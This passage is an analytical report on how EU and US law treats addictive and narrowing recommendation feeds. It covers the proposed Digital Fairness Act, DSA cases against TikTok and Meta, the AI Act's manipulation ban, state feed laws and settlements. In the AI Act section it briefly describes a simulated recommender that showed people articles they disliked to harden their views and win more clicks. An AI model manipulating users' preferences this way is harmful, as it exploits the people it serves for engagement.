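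Infobae and Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), also name infinite scrolling among the features people could turn off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal says the article also covers autoplay, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI.

Neither list includes personalised recommendation. The options the Commission considered in early 2025 did include letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Going by these accounts, Article 17 would let Maya stop the next song from playing automatically but would not change how the service picks it.

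The switch could still help Maya. Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet* explains the reasoning behind the proposal, which is that endless scrolling and autoplay remove the natural moments to stop. An infinite feed has no equivalent of a newspaper's last page. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a pause might give the reflective self a chance to step in. It would also give Maya a moment to look for something other than techno. But the switch addresses overuse more directly than narrowing, and someone could turn off all four features and still be choosing from an ever narrower selection.

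The proposal would also make the switch harder to get around. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. A blacklist of ten deceptive designs includes making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. A company that buried the switch, reset it at every visit or kept asking Maya to turn autoplay back on would risk breaking the law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

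The list in Article 17 could also grow. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to update it by delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation. They point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then apply to a design that keeps people scrolling, even if they never buy anything.

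### On or off by default

Under Article 17, the features would stay on until the user turned them off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off for everyone until the user turned them on. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly out of concern that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She opposes the decision, and her short account may not fully represent the reasoning behind it.

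The concern about consumer experience is partly justified. Someone who puts on an album while cooking wants the next song to play and would be annoyed if it didn't. People who like a feature that is off by default would have to look for it, and some would never learn that it exists. Services funded by advertising, including small ones that have done little to cause the problem, would lose income as people spent less time on them.

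Before the proposal came out, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for the reverse. It wanted features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off until the user explicitly chose them, with a single, clearly visible way to turn them off again. Several members of the European Parliament made similar objections in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Kim van Sparrentak called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Kathleen Van Brempt said that an off switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user, although the apps are designed to undermine that user's choice. Liesbet Sommen asked why the safer settings proposed for children couldn't apply to adults too.

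The Commission's consultation suggests that public opinion favours the critics. Lloyd-Taylor, in *European Commission issues responses to digital fairness consultation*, reports that most participants wanted addictive features off by default for all users. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% favoured an opt-in, but this is a share of the respondents who already supported EU action on addictive design. People who answer consultations are also unlikely to be typical users.

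Part of the disagreement is about who should have to change the setting. Suppose that, on reflection, 60 of every 100 users would prefer autoplay off and 40 would prefer it on, and that only one in ten people with the wrong setting changes it.

| Default | Who has to act | Users left with a setting they don't want |
|---|---|---|
| On | The 60 who prefer it off | 54 |
| Off | The 40 who prefer it on | 36 |
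| Off, and the company makes switching on so easy that half of them do it | The 40 who prefer it on | 20 |

The third row contains the best argument for an opt-in. A company that profits from autoplay has every reason to help people turn it on and little reason to help them turn it off. The conclusion depends on the first assumption, however. If only 30 users preferred autoplay off, the "on" default would leave 27 people with the wrong setting, while the "off" default would leave 63, or 35 if the company helped people switch. The company's encouragement could also lead people who prefer autoplay off to turn it on.

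Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made consent needlessly difficult to navigate and the public's frustration became an argument for weakening privacy law. But the comparison also counts against her own side. Cookie consent is opt-in, and banners multiplied because companies needed people to say yes. An "off" default for autoplay would give companies the same motive to pester users, so it would depend heavily on the ban on repeated requests. Her legal objection seems stronger. Some of these features might already be unlawful under the proposal's general ban on manipulative design, and a company could cite the off switch in its defence.

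The Socialists and Democrats, Van Brempt's group in the Parliament, also want non-personalised recommendations to be the default. The case for this is less clear than for turning off autoplay. Personalisation seems to have had opposite effects on variety at Spotify and Netflix, and Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content. Long-standing users would also keep the follows they had acquired under the old ranking. New users would at least be profiled only if they chose to be, which matters under Ammann's test even if their range of interests turned out the same.

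Regulators could measure how much a default affects people's settings before fixing it in law. A platform would turn autoplay on for half its new users and off for the other half, make the switch equally visible to both groups, and count how many in each group had autoplay on after six months. If the shares were about the same, people would be choosing for themselves and the default would hardly matter. With the numbers in the table's first two rows, 94% of the first group and 4% of the second would have it on, so the settings would be almost no evidence of what people wanted. The same test would work for a non-profiling feed, and would be far more informative than counting how many people had found and switched to it.

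## Supervising platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

A platform knows better than anyone what its feed shows people and whether its safeguards work, but it has little reason to publish results that make it look bad. The DSA lets the European Commission demand this evidence from very large platforms and fine them if they fail to assess or reduce the risks their services create. The Commission has used these powers to investigate the feeds of TikTok and Meta, but by early November 2026 it had not announced a final decision on either company's feeds.

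### From risk report to fine

Article 34 first requires the platform to assess every year the systemic risks that come from the design and use of its service. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists the four categories it must cover: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and public health and minors, including physical and mental well-being. The platform must consider how its recommender system affects these risks. Article 35 then requires it to adopt measures that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the risks it found. These can include changes to the recommender or default settings.

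Article 37 also requires the platform to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its obligations and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The law sets no numerical threshold for whether a safeguard is "effective", so two careful auditors could disagree about the same one.

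Under Article 40, outside researchers who study systemic risks, or the measures against them, can apply for data that the platform doesn't publish. The regulator in the country where the platform is established (Ireland, for TikTok and Meta) vets the researchers and sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes if the request would endanger its security or trade secrets. This is the most useful part of the law for studying narrowing, because what a feed shows one person isn't public. But researchers can only ask for data that already exist, so they can't order the platform to run a new experiment.

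Platforms must also give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to do so. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA "in direct tension" with the EU's data protection law, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

The Commission shares supervision with national regulators, who work with it in the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings. The platform may then read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the Board. The case can end with binding commitments from the platform, or with a decision that it broke the law and a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The TikTok case has gone through most of these steps,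 according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) and Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | The Commission opens proceedings |
| October 2025 | Preliminary findings on researchers' access to public data |
| December 2025 | TikTok makes binding commitments on advertising transparency, which closes that part of the case |
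| 6 February 2026 | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
| July 2026 | Preliminary findings on the protection of minors |
| 6 November 2026 | Preliminary findings on the "rabbit hole effect" |

The Commission took more than two and a half years after opening the TikTok case to issue findings about the recommender. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *TikTok's "addictive design" provisionally found to be a breach of the DSA* (2026) that X waited 17 months between preliminary findings and a decision. At that pace, the decision on TikTok's rabbit holes would come in about April 2028, and TikTok may have replaced the algorithm that the Commission investigated by then.

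Tech Policy Press' *The EU wants to label addictive design a systemic risk* takes the maximum fine of 6% of turnover to apply to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025. The maximum would then be about $11 billion. By comparison, X was fined €120 million for breaching the transparency rules.

### The findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes"

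The findings of 6 November concern the "For You" feed, TikTok's main stream of personalised videos. Isola describes a rabbit hole as a stream of recommendations that becomes narrower and sometimes more extreme as a person keeps responding to it. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the algorithm recommends more of them. The Commission thinks such repetition can increase sadness or anxiety, lower self-esteem, and worsen eating disorders. The harm can build up even if every video complies with TikTok's rules.

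The Commission alleges that TikTok breached Article 34 by not adequately assessing how an algorithm driven by engagement signals could draw people into these sequences and put their well-being at risk. Under Article 35, it finds two safeguards ineffective. According to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, TikTok's measures to diversify recommendations don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos, including videos about mental health struggles and body image. The Commission also thinks viewing time can outweigh a user's clicks on the "not interested" button.

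The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly (Khaleej Times, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed*, 2026).

Dropping viewing time is the most drastic of these, because viewing time is the only signal viewers can't avoid giving. Suppose a feed scores each video by adding the share of it that a viewer is predicted to watch to the predicted chance that she will like it, then subtracting 0.2 if she has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. She spends a long time watching dieting videos but rarely likes them.

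| | Dieting video | Cooking video | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| With viewing time | 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 | Dieting |
| Without viewing time | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.15 | Cooking |
| Without viewing time, if she often likes dieting videos | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.15 | Dieting |

Removing viewing time makes the button work for someone who only watches. It is less help to someone who also presses "like" on the videos that upset her, so TikTok would have to give the button more weight as well.

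TikTok rejects the findings. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The quoted statement gives no figures for how often people see similar videos. The Commission has published only a summary of its findings, so outsiders can't yet check its evidence, but they can read TikTok's own account of the risk.

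### TikTok's own risk report

TikTok's 2025 risk report discusses rabbit holes under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola notes that TikTok accepts much of the Commission's premise. The company acknowledges that recommendations based on interests and past engagement may narrow the range of what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when the videos are within the rules. The dispute is therefore mainly about how large the risk is and whether TikTok has done enough about it.

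An auditor would find no separate rating for that risk. TikTok rates a single broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which includes spending too long on the app, Concentrated Content, comparing oneself with others and, for minors, dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity as Medium-High, its probability as Likely, and its overall risk as Medium-High before safeguards and Medium after them. If dangerous challenges became rarer while rabbit holes became more common, the rating could stay the same. The rating also doesn't separate minors from adults. For adults, TikTok attributes the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", although Article 34 requires platforms to assess the effect of the recommender's design.

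TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, which means not showing users a series of similar videos on certain themes. Chapman and Steinberg list borderline extreme dieting and fitness, adult nudity and sexual activity, and mental health narratives among these themes. TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so an auditor has no fixed standard to test against.

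A limit on consecutive similar videos would also let TikTok show many of them. If the feed always put at least four other videos between two about sadness, someone who watched 300 videos in a day could still see 60 about sadness. If the feed spaced out dieting videos separately in the same way, she could see another 60 of those. Two-fifths of her feed would then be about sadness or dieting, and TikTok could still truthfully say that it never showed her two similar videos in a row.

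As evidence for the Medium rating, TikTok cites its removal of videos that broke its rules. According to Chapman and Steinberg, from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities, all after users had reported them. But removal is a different safeguard from dispersion, which applies to videos that TikTok allows. TikTok could remove many more videos and still repeatedly show someone permitted videos on the same theme.

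TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered hashtags or keywords by March 2025. These rules apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so this is less than 6% of TikTok's users there, and probably much less. The number doesn't show whether the filtered videos disappeared from people's feeds, or whether the people most at risk had used the filter.

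TikTok's report is fairly typical in this respect. Chapman and Steinberg found that the first two years of platforms' risk reports contained no metrics for judging whether safeguards worked. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which covers risks to elections and civic discourse, found no substantive progress between the first and second rounds of reports. The Board's yearly overview has done little to raise the standard of reporting. Slaughter and May note that its 2025 edition described what platforms do without calling any of it good practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board should examine the platforms' claims critically and draw more on analyses by academics and civil society organisations.

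### Evidence that would have been enough

TikTok probably could have reported much more. Chapman and Steinberg compare its risk reports with internal documents from US lawsuits. The documents show that TikTok tracks usage in detail by age and time of day. In one table, the top tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours a day on the app. Internal studies also found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

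The documents also suggest that TikTok limited how well its safeguards could work. Its head of research and development wrote that the company could accept its screen-time tools reducing time spent by 5% for groups such as minors and excessive users. For someone who spends four hours a day on the app, that is 12 minutes. An auditor who finds that a safeguard has little effect should therefore ask whether the company capped that effect before launch.

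These documents should be read cautiously because much of the released material supports the plaintiffs' arguments, and the defendants say they haven't had a full opportunity to present other evidence. Many of the figures are undated or cover only the United States. Some can't describe the same group of people: one expert counts nearly 9 million American minors who used TikTok for more than 3.5 hours a day, while another counts 10 million users, presumably also American minors, who used it for more than six. The documents also contain little about the recommender. They are good evidence that TikTok can measure usage closely, but not that it has measured repetition.

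An adequate report would have answered four questions.

| Question | What TikTok reported | What would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people end up in rabbit holes? | One rating for a broad category | The share of users, by age group, for whom distressing themes exceeded a stated part of a week's feed |
| Does the feed become more extreme? | Little information | Severity ratings of the videos shown in the days after someone first watches one on the theme |
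| Does dispersion reduce repetition? | Numbers of removed videos | A comparison of repetition in random groups with weaker and stronger dispersion |
| Do user controls work? | The number of people who had used a filter | The share of similar videos before and after people reject them, compared with a group whose rejections have no effect for a few days |

The first answer has to describe the users most affected, because an average can hide them. If distressing videos make up 40% of the feed for 2% of users and 1% for everyone else, the average is only about 1.8%.

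Answering the third question by switching dispersion off for a random group would put vulnerable people at risk. TikTok could instead give one group a stricter version and leave everyone else with the current one. It would need about 11,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of its users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% in the share of users in rabbit holes.

TikTok would also need to ask some people in both groups about their mood and sleep, because exposure isn't the same as harm. Test accounts could provide an outside check. In research published in 2023, Amnesty International used accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and signalled an interest in mental health, then examined what the feed recommended within 20 minutes. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) concludes that the platform had not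 fixed the problem about 18 months later. TikTok could meet the Commission's demand for regular testing by repeating a test like this after every major change to the algorithm. Such tests would not show how many real teenagers behave like the test accounts.

With these results, a regulator could argue with TikTok about a specific figure, but someone would still have to decide whether 1.5% of users in rabbit holes is acceptable. The DSA doesn't set a threshold, and the Commission has published no guidance on Articles 34 and 35 that would settle the question.

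### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The February preliminary findings against TikTok covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

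On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. The Commission wants Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommenders less dependent on engagement, according to Erkul Dayanç (2026) of the news agency Anadolu. Meta can examine the findings and respond in writing before any decision.

The American documents support the Commission's doubts about voluntary tools. Chapman and Steinberg report that very few minors adopted the two companies' main safety tools, in many cases less than 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. A company that makes such a prediction and still lists the reminder as a safeguard is citing a measure it expects to have almost no effect.

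The November case goes further than the February one. A senior official told AFP that the earlier findings concerned features such as notifications, while the later ones concerned the algorithm itself. The official admitted that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model. mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026) reports that the Commission has accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but has not yet fined it. It also attributes the 0.2% figure for use of TikTok's non-profiling feed to a Commission official.

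American litigation has produced some restrictions sooner. In September 2026 TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers.

The law firm Slaughter and May, which represents businesses, objects that the DSA never defines addictive design. The term's only basis is two recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding on their own. The firm argues that a platform can't know when high engagement becomes illegal, and that demanding an app redesign is a major leap from finding a safeguard ineffective. It also wants the Commission to show that particular features cause harm rather than merely correlate with it, and that no less intrusive remedy would work.

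The complaint about uncertainty is fair, because a platform trying to comply can't look up how much repetition is too much. The objection to redesign is weaker, because Article 35 mentions changes to a service's design and its recommender. The demand for proof of harm applies to only part of the case. To establish a breach of Article 34, the Commission has to show that TikTok did not assess a risk properly, and the gaps in the 2025 report are relevant evidence even if the effect on teenagers turns out to be small. A heavy intervention under Article 35 should require stronger evidence about both causes and milder alternatives.

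Slaughter and May also describe the procedure as a form of self-incrimination, because a platform must explain why its own service is dangerous. This gives companies a reason to keep their reports vague, since measuring rabbit holes carefully would give the regulator evidence against them. Treating a vague assessment as a breach in itself, as the Commission proposes to do with TikTok, is probably the only way to make careful measurement the safer choice.

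### Harms outside the listed risks

None of the DSA's four categories of systemic risk is about what people value. Maya could hear nothing but techno for a year without becoming anxious, missing an election or seeing anything illegal. Even if her music service knew it had narrowed her tastes, the law wouldn't clearly require it to report this. If the service were too small to count as a very large platform, it would have no duty to assess systemic risks.

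A regulator could try to fit narrowing into one of the existing risk categories. If a feed stopped showing people news from outside their own political camp, the platform might have to assess this as a risk to civic discourse or to the right to receive information. Losing interests might also count as a harm to mental well-being when it accompanies compulsive use. It would be harder to argue that losing interest in folk music violates a fundamental right, and the Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta don't test that argument.

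The TikTok case shows how a broad investigation can shrink. When the Commission opened the case in 2024, it said it would also look at the platform's effect on radicalisation, according to BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024). The November findings concentrate on mental health. Asked about radicalisation, an official said the evidence on mental health was the strongest, mitk.am reports. Radicalisation is at least a change in what people believe and care about, and researchers have studied it for years. There is much less evidence of value narrowing, so the Commission would be even less likely to build a case on it.

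This limit also affects research, because Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks in the EU. A team that wanted to measure whether a feed narrows the range of things people care about would have to connect the study to well-being, fundamental rights or civic discourse, or the regulator could reject its application.

Recital 67 is the part of the DSA closest to Ammann's concern. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) says it warns against practices that distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions. However, the recital is not binding, and it deals with deceptive interface design, so it fits a setting that keeps reverting after users change it better than a playlist that slowly becomes less varied.

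The changes the Commission wants could still help against narrowing. Viewing time affects the ranking of every subject, so removing it would also change how the feed ranks videos about subjects such as football and techno. Stricter dispersion would help only on the sensitive themes TikTok applies it to. Giving more weight to explicit preferences could narrow some feeds, since people asked about political posts tend to prefer their own side. If TikTok makes these changes, it should measure how varied people's feeds are, as well as how much they are exposed to distressing videos.

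### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Unlike the DSA's rules on systemic risk, the ban covers providers and users of any size. But Article 5(1)(a), which contains the ban, applies only if several conditions are met together. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

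Maya's playlist meets almost none of these conditions. The service plays the songs openly and tells her nothing false about them. Her taste shifts a little with each session, so she may never make a single decision that she would otherwise have made differently. Losing her interest in folk music might matter a great deal to her, but a court would probably not consider it significant harm.

A teenager who sees hundreds of dieting videos has a stronger case, since an eating disorder is clearly a significant harm. Even so, the repetition may hurt her by making her feel worse, without distorting her decisions. Article 5(1)(b) seems to fit better, because it bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires a material distortion of her behaviour, and the regulator would have to show that the system exploits her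 age rather than responding to everyone's clicks in the same way.

The ban might reach a recommender that plans ahead. The simulated system built by Kasirzadeh and Evans showed people articles they disliked to harden their views and collect more clicks later. If a real platform's system did this, it would look much more like manipulation than one-step ranking does. A court would then have to decide whether a strategy that emerged from training, and that nobody at the company intended, is "purposefully manipulative". The regulator would also need evidence of preference shifts that platforms don't publish.

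The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover most of the recommenders that worried Hildebrandt (2022), because the adopted act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary social media or music feeds. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, she argued that platforms have a commercial reason to shift users' preferences towards whatever is profitable. She expected the proposed act to counter this by requiring developers of high-risk recommenders to document that their systems were reliable and responsibly designed.

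## Laws that restrict personalised feeds, and the challenges to them

The DSA requires very large platforms to find and reduce the risks their feeds create, but lets them choose most of the measures. Several newer laws instead forbid certain kinds of ranking for certain users, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a safeguard was too weak. But legislators then have to define the forbidden ranking in advance, and in the United States platforms can argue that the ban restricts their speech.

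| Law | What it restricts | Whom it protects | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds and night-time notifications without parental consent | Under-18s | State attorney general | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
| California's SB 976 | Personalised feeds without parental consent | Under-18s | State attorney general | An appeals court let it take effect in 2025, and three companies then sued |
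| California's AB 1709 | Personalised feeds, autoplay and similar features | Under-16s | State attorney general | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with three lawsuits against it |
| EU guidelines on minors | Reliance on engagement signals, and features that encourage excessive use | Under-18s | European Commission and national regulators | Voluntary, but regulators use them to judge compliance with the DSA |
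| EU KIDS Act | The same, plus accounts for under-15s on risky services | Under-18s | The same | A proposal that Parliament and the member states must still agree on |
| China's 2022 rules | Algorithms that induce addiction, and feeds without an off switch | Everyone | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | In force since March 2022 |

### Defining the forbidden feed in New York and California

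New York passed its law in 2024, but the law couldn't take effect until the attorney general had written detailed rules, which she released on 28 July 2026. According to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act*, an "addictive feed" is a feed of posts made or shared by users, which the platform selects or orders using information persistently tied to the user or their device, or the user's earlier interactions with such posts. The definition depends on the data the platform uses, so the state doesn't have to show that anyone is addicted.

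Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act* lists what the law exempts: search results, private messages, posts from accounts and groups the user follows, and the next item in an existing series from the same source. The law applies only to platforms where personalised feeds take up at least 20% of the time that monthly users spend. If people spend 50 minutes a day on an app and 12 of them in its personalised feed, the share is 24%, which is above the threshold.

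Lawyers disagree about which smaller platforms the rules cover. Hunton says the rules exclude any platform with fewer than five million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors, unless minors are its main audience. According to Mondaq's account, reaching either number is enough for a platform to be covered. An app with six million monthly users, 10,000 of them minors, would be exempt on the first reading and covered on the second.

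Under New York's final rules, a platform that wants to give a minor a personalised feed must first tell the minor that the law requires a parent's consent, then get the minor's permission to ask the parent. If the answer is no, the platform must still give the minor access to the same content without the personalised feed, according to Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark*. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation, but can't take action until after 24 July 2027.

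California's SB 976, also from 2024, likewise requires parental consent. Even with consent, a child may use the personalised feed for only an hour a day unless a parent gives further permission. AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is stricter. According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, the law bars platforms from giving under-16s an addictive feed, autoplay or any other feature the attorney general adds by regulation. Under-16s can keep their accounts if the platform withholds these features.

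The penalties are also much heavier than New York's. *Meta, Google, and TikTok Sue California Over Teen Social Media Law*, by da Costa, reports maximum penalties of $50,000 per affected minor for knowing violations and $25,000 for negligent ones. A platform that knowingly showed the feed to 100,000 children could owe up to $5 billion.

None of these definitions mentions variety. Under New York's law, a platform could show a 16-year-old who follows only techno DJs nothing but techno, in order of posting, and still comply. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that an algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow, teenagers who already use these apps would also keep part of their old feed, so the law would most help those who haven't yet joined.

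### Whether ranking by past behaviour is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict speech, and courts have long held that it protects choosing and arranging other people's words. For example, a state can't order a newspaper to print a politician's reply to an article. The companies say they are in the newspaper's position. Sud.ua's *TikTok, Meta та Google судяться з Каліфорнією через закон* reports that TikTok made this comparison in its suit against California's SB 976. Meta argued that, by California's logic, museums and bookshops would have to arrange their exhibits and books at random.

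The bookshop comparison seems weak, because a shop arranges its shelves once for everybody and a chronological feed isn't random. The newspaper comparison is stronger, because the Supreme Court has partly accepted it. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which involved a trade association for internet companies, the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards for content.

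Moody did not give First Amendment protection to algorithmic curation in general, although Burke, Lee and King (2024) read it that way in *KOSA's Path Forward*. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online, without regard to independent content standards. Justice Barrett wrote in a separate opinion that the First Amendment analysis might be different for an algorithm that just shows people what it predicts they will like.

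Most large feeds fall between the two cases. A platform typically removes posts that break its rules, then ranks the rest mainly by predicted engagement. It could argue that the ranking weights are editorial choices, since they determine which responses count as success. But a weight on viewing time involves no judgment about any particular post. It would favour a lecture and a fight equally if people watched both to the end. A court therefore has to decide whether the editorial judgment involved in removing posts also protects the ranking of those that remain.

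A platform that ranks by quality ratings or constructiveness has a stronger claim that its ranking is speech than one that ranks by clicks alone, because it is judging the content. A ban on personalised ranking would therefore be harder to defend when applied to feeds that designers have tried to improve than when applied to the crudest ones. Legislators could reduce this problem by restricting the use of engagement signals and leaving content-based ranking alone.

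NetChoice challenged SB 976 in court in November 2024. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the association could not challenge the feed provisions on its members' behalf, because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. The law could take effect while the case continued (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). The court refused a rehearing on 13 November, and that month TikTok, Meta and Google each sued in their own names. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, describe these suits as a revival of the challenge.

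This ruling was a narrow win for California. The court required evidence about particular algorithms, and did not hold that personalised feeds fall outside the First Amendment. That evidence could also be useful to outsiders, since companies would have to explain in court how much their feeds depend on users' behaviour and how much on the companies' own standards.

If a court finds that ranking is speech, California can still win. Judges usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its message, unless the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. If the law restricts speech for other reasons, the state has to show only that it serves an important aim without burdening much more speech than necessary. California can argue that this easier test applies because its laws cover feeds regardless of their content. The companies can answer that parental controls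 would achieve the same aim with less interference. If ranking is not speech, the state needs little more than a rational purpose, unless the law still restricts minors' own right to receive information.

The three companies sued again on 4 November 2026, this time over AB 1709. They also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. TikTok adds that terms such as "reasonable measures" and "autoplay" are too vague to enforce. According to IBTimes UK, no court had ruled on these suits by 6 November. Da Costa notes that each company is suing for itself, so a victory for one would not automatically protect the others.

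A court could also uphold only part of the law. Burke and colleagues separate content algorithms, which in their view directly involve protected speech, from design features such as infinite scroll, which they think a legislature can restrict. A court that accepted this distinction would uphold the ban on autoplay and strike down the ban on personalised feeds. Teenagers might then spend less time on the apps, but their feeds would still be personalised.

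### Suing over the design

Lawsuits for damages can change feeds without a new law, because people who say a platform harmed them can treat it as a badly designed product. They have to base their claims on the design and not on what other users posted, or Section 230 may block them. Cybernews' *Meta, Alphabet, ByteDance must face social media addiction lawsuits* describes an early test from 2023. A federal judge in California let hundreds of claims on behalf of children go ahead. She accepted, for instance, that failing to verify ages could cause harm distinct from that done by posts. But she dismissed some of the defective design claims.

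Legal Reader's *TikTok Agrees to $100m Settlement in Alabama Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* reports that a Los Angeles jury in a 2026 case found that Meta and YouTube, among others, had deliberately built their platforms to hold young people's attention and had ignored the possible effects on their mental health. Such a verdict doesn't require other platforms to change anything, but it makes settling more attractive.

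In August Meta settled claims by nearly every state, which ended another trial. New York's attorney general said Meta could pay the states up to $17.1 billion, while Meta put the total at about $18 billion. Part of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt specified measures and make matching payments, and neither had joined by early November. Meta has to set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, restrict their use at night and limit notifications during school hours. Teenagers can also choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make it the default.

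TikTok settled with Alabama in September, days before what would have been the first trial of a state's claims against it. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* lists the terms for teenagers in the state:

- an optional feed without personalisation
- a two-hour daily limit, and no use between midnight and 6 a.m.
- a prompt to take a break after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes
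- private accounts by default, and no cosmetic procedure filters

Reports of the payment differ. The attorney general's office announced at least $100 million and a maximum of $300 million. Anews' *TikTok to pay Alabama $116M to settle youth safety lawsuit* (2026) gives $116 million in restitution, plus a fund of about $183 million that depends on other states reaching similar agreements, for a total of about $300 million. A Montgomery judge issued the settlement as a consent decree, a court order that both sides agreed to, and TikTok did not admit wrongdoing.

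The settlements have produced breaks and time limits much like those the European Commission has been seeking from TikTok and Meta under the DSA. The option of an unpersonalised feed is the term relevant to narrowing, but it is the weakest one. TikTok's time limit applies by default, while teenagers have to find the unpersonalised feed themselves. Very few minors adopted the two companies' earlier safety tools. Meta's unpersonalised feed is more promising because a parent can switch it on. A state negotiating the next settlement could ask for the unpersonalised feed to be the default and require the company to publish how many teenagers keep it.

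### The EU's guidelines and the KIDS Act

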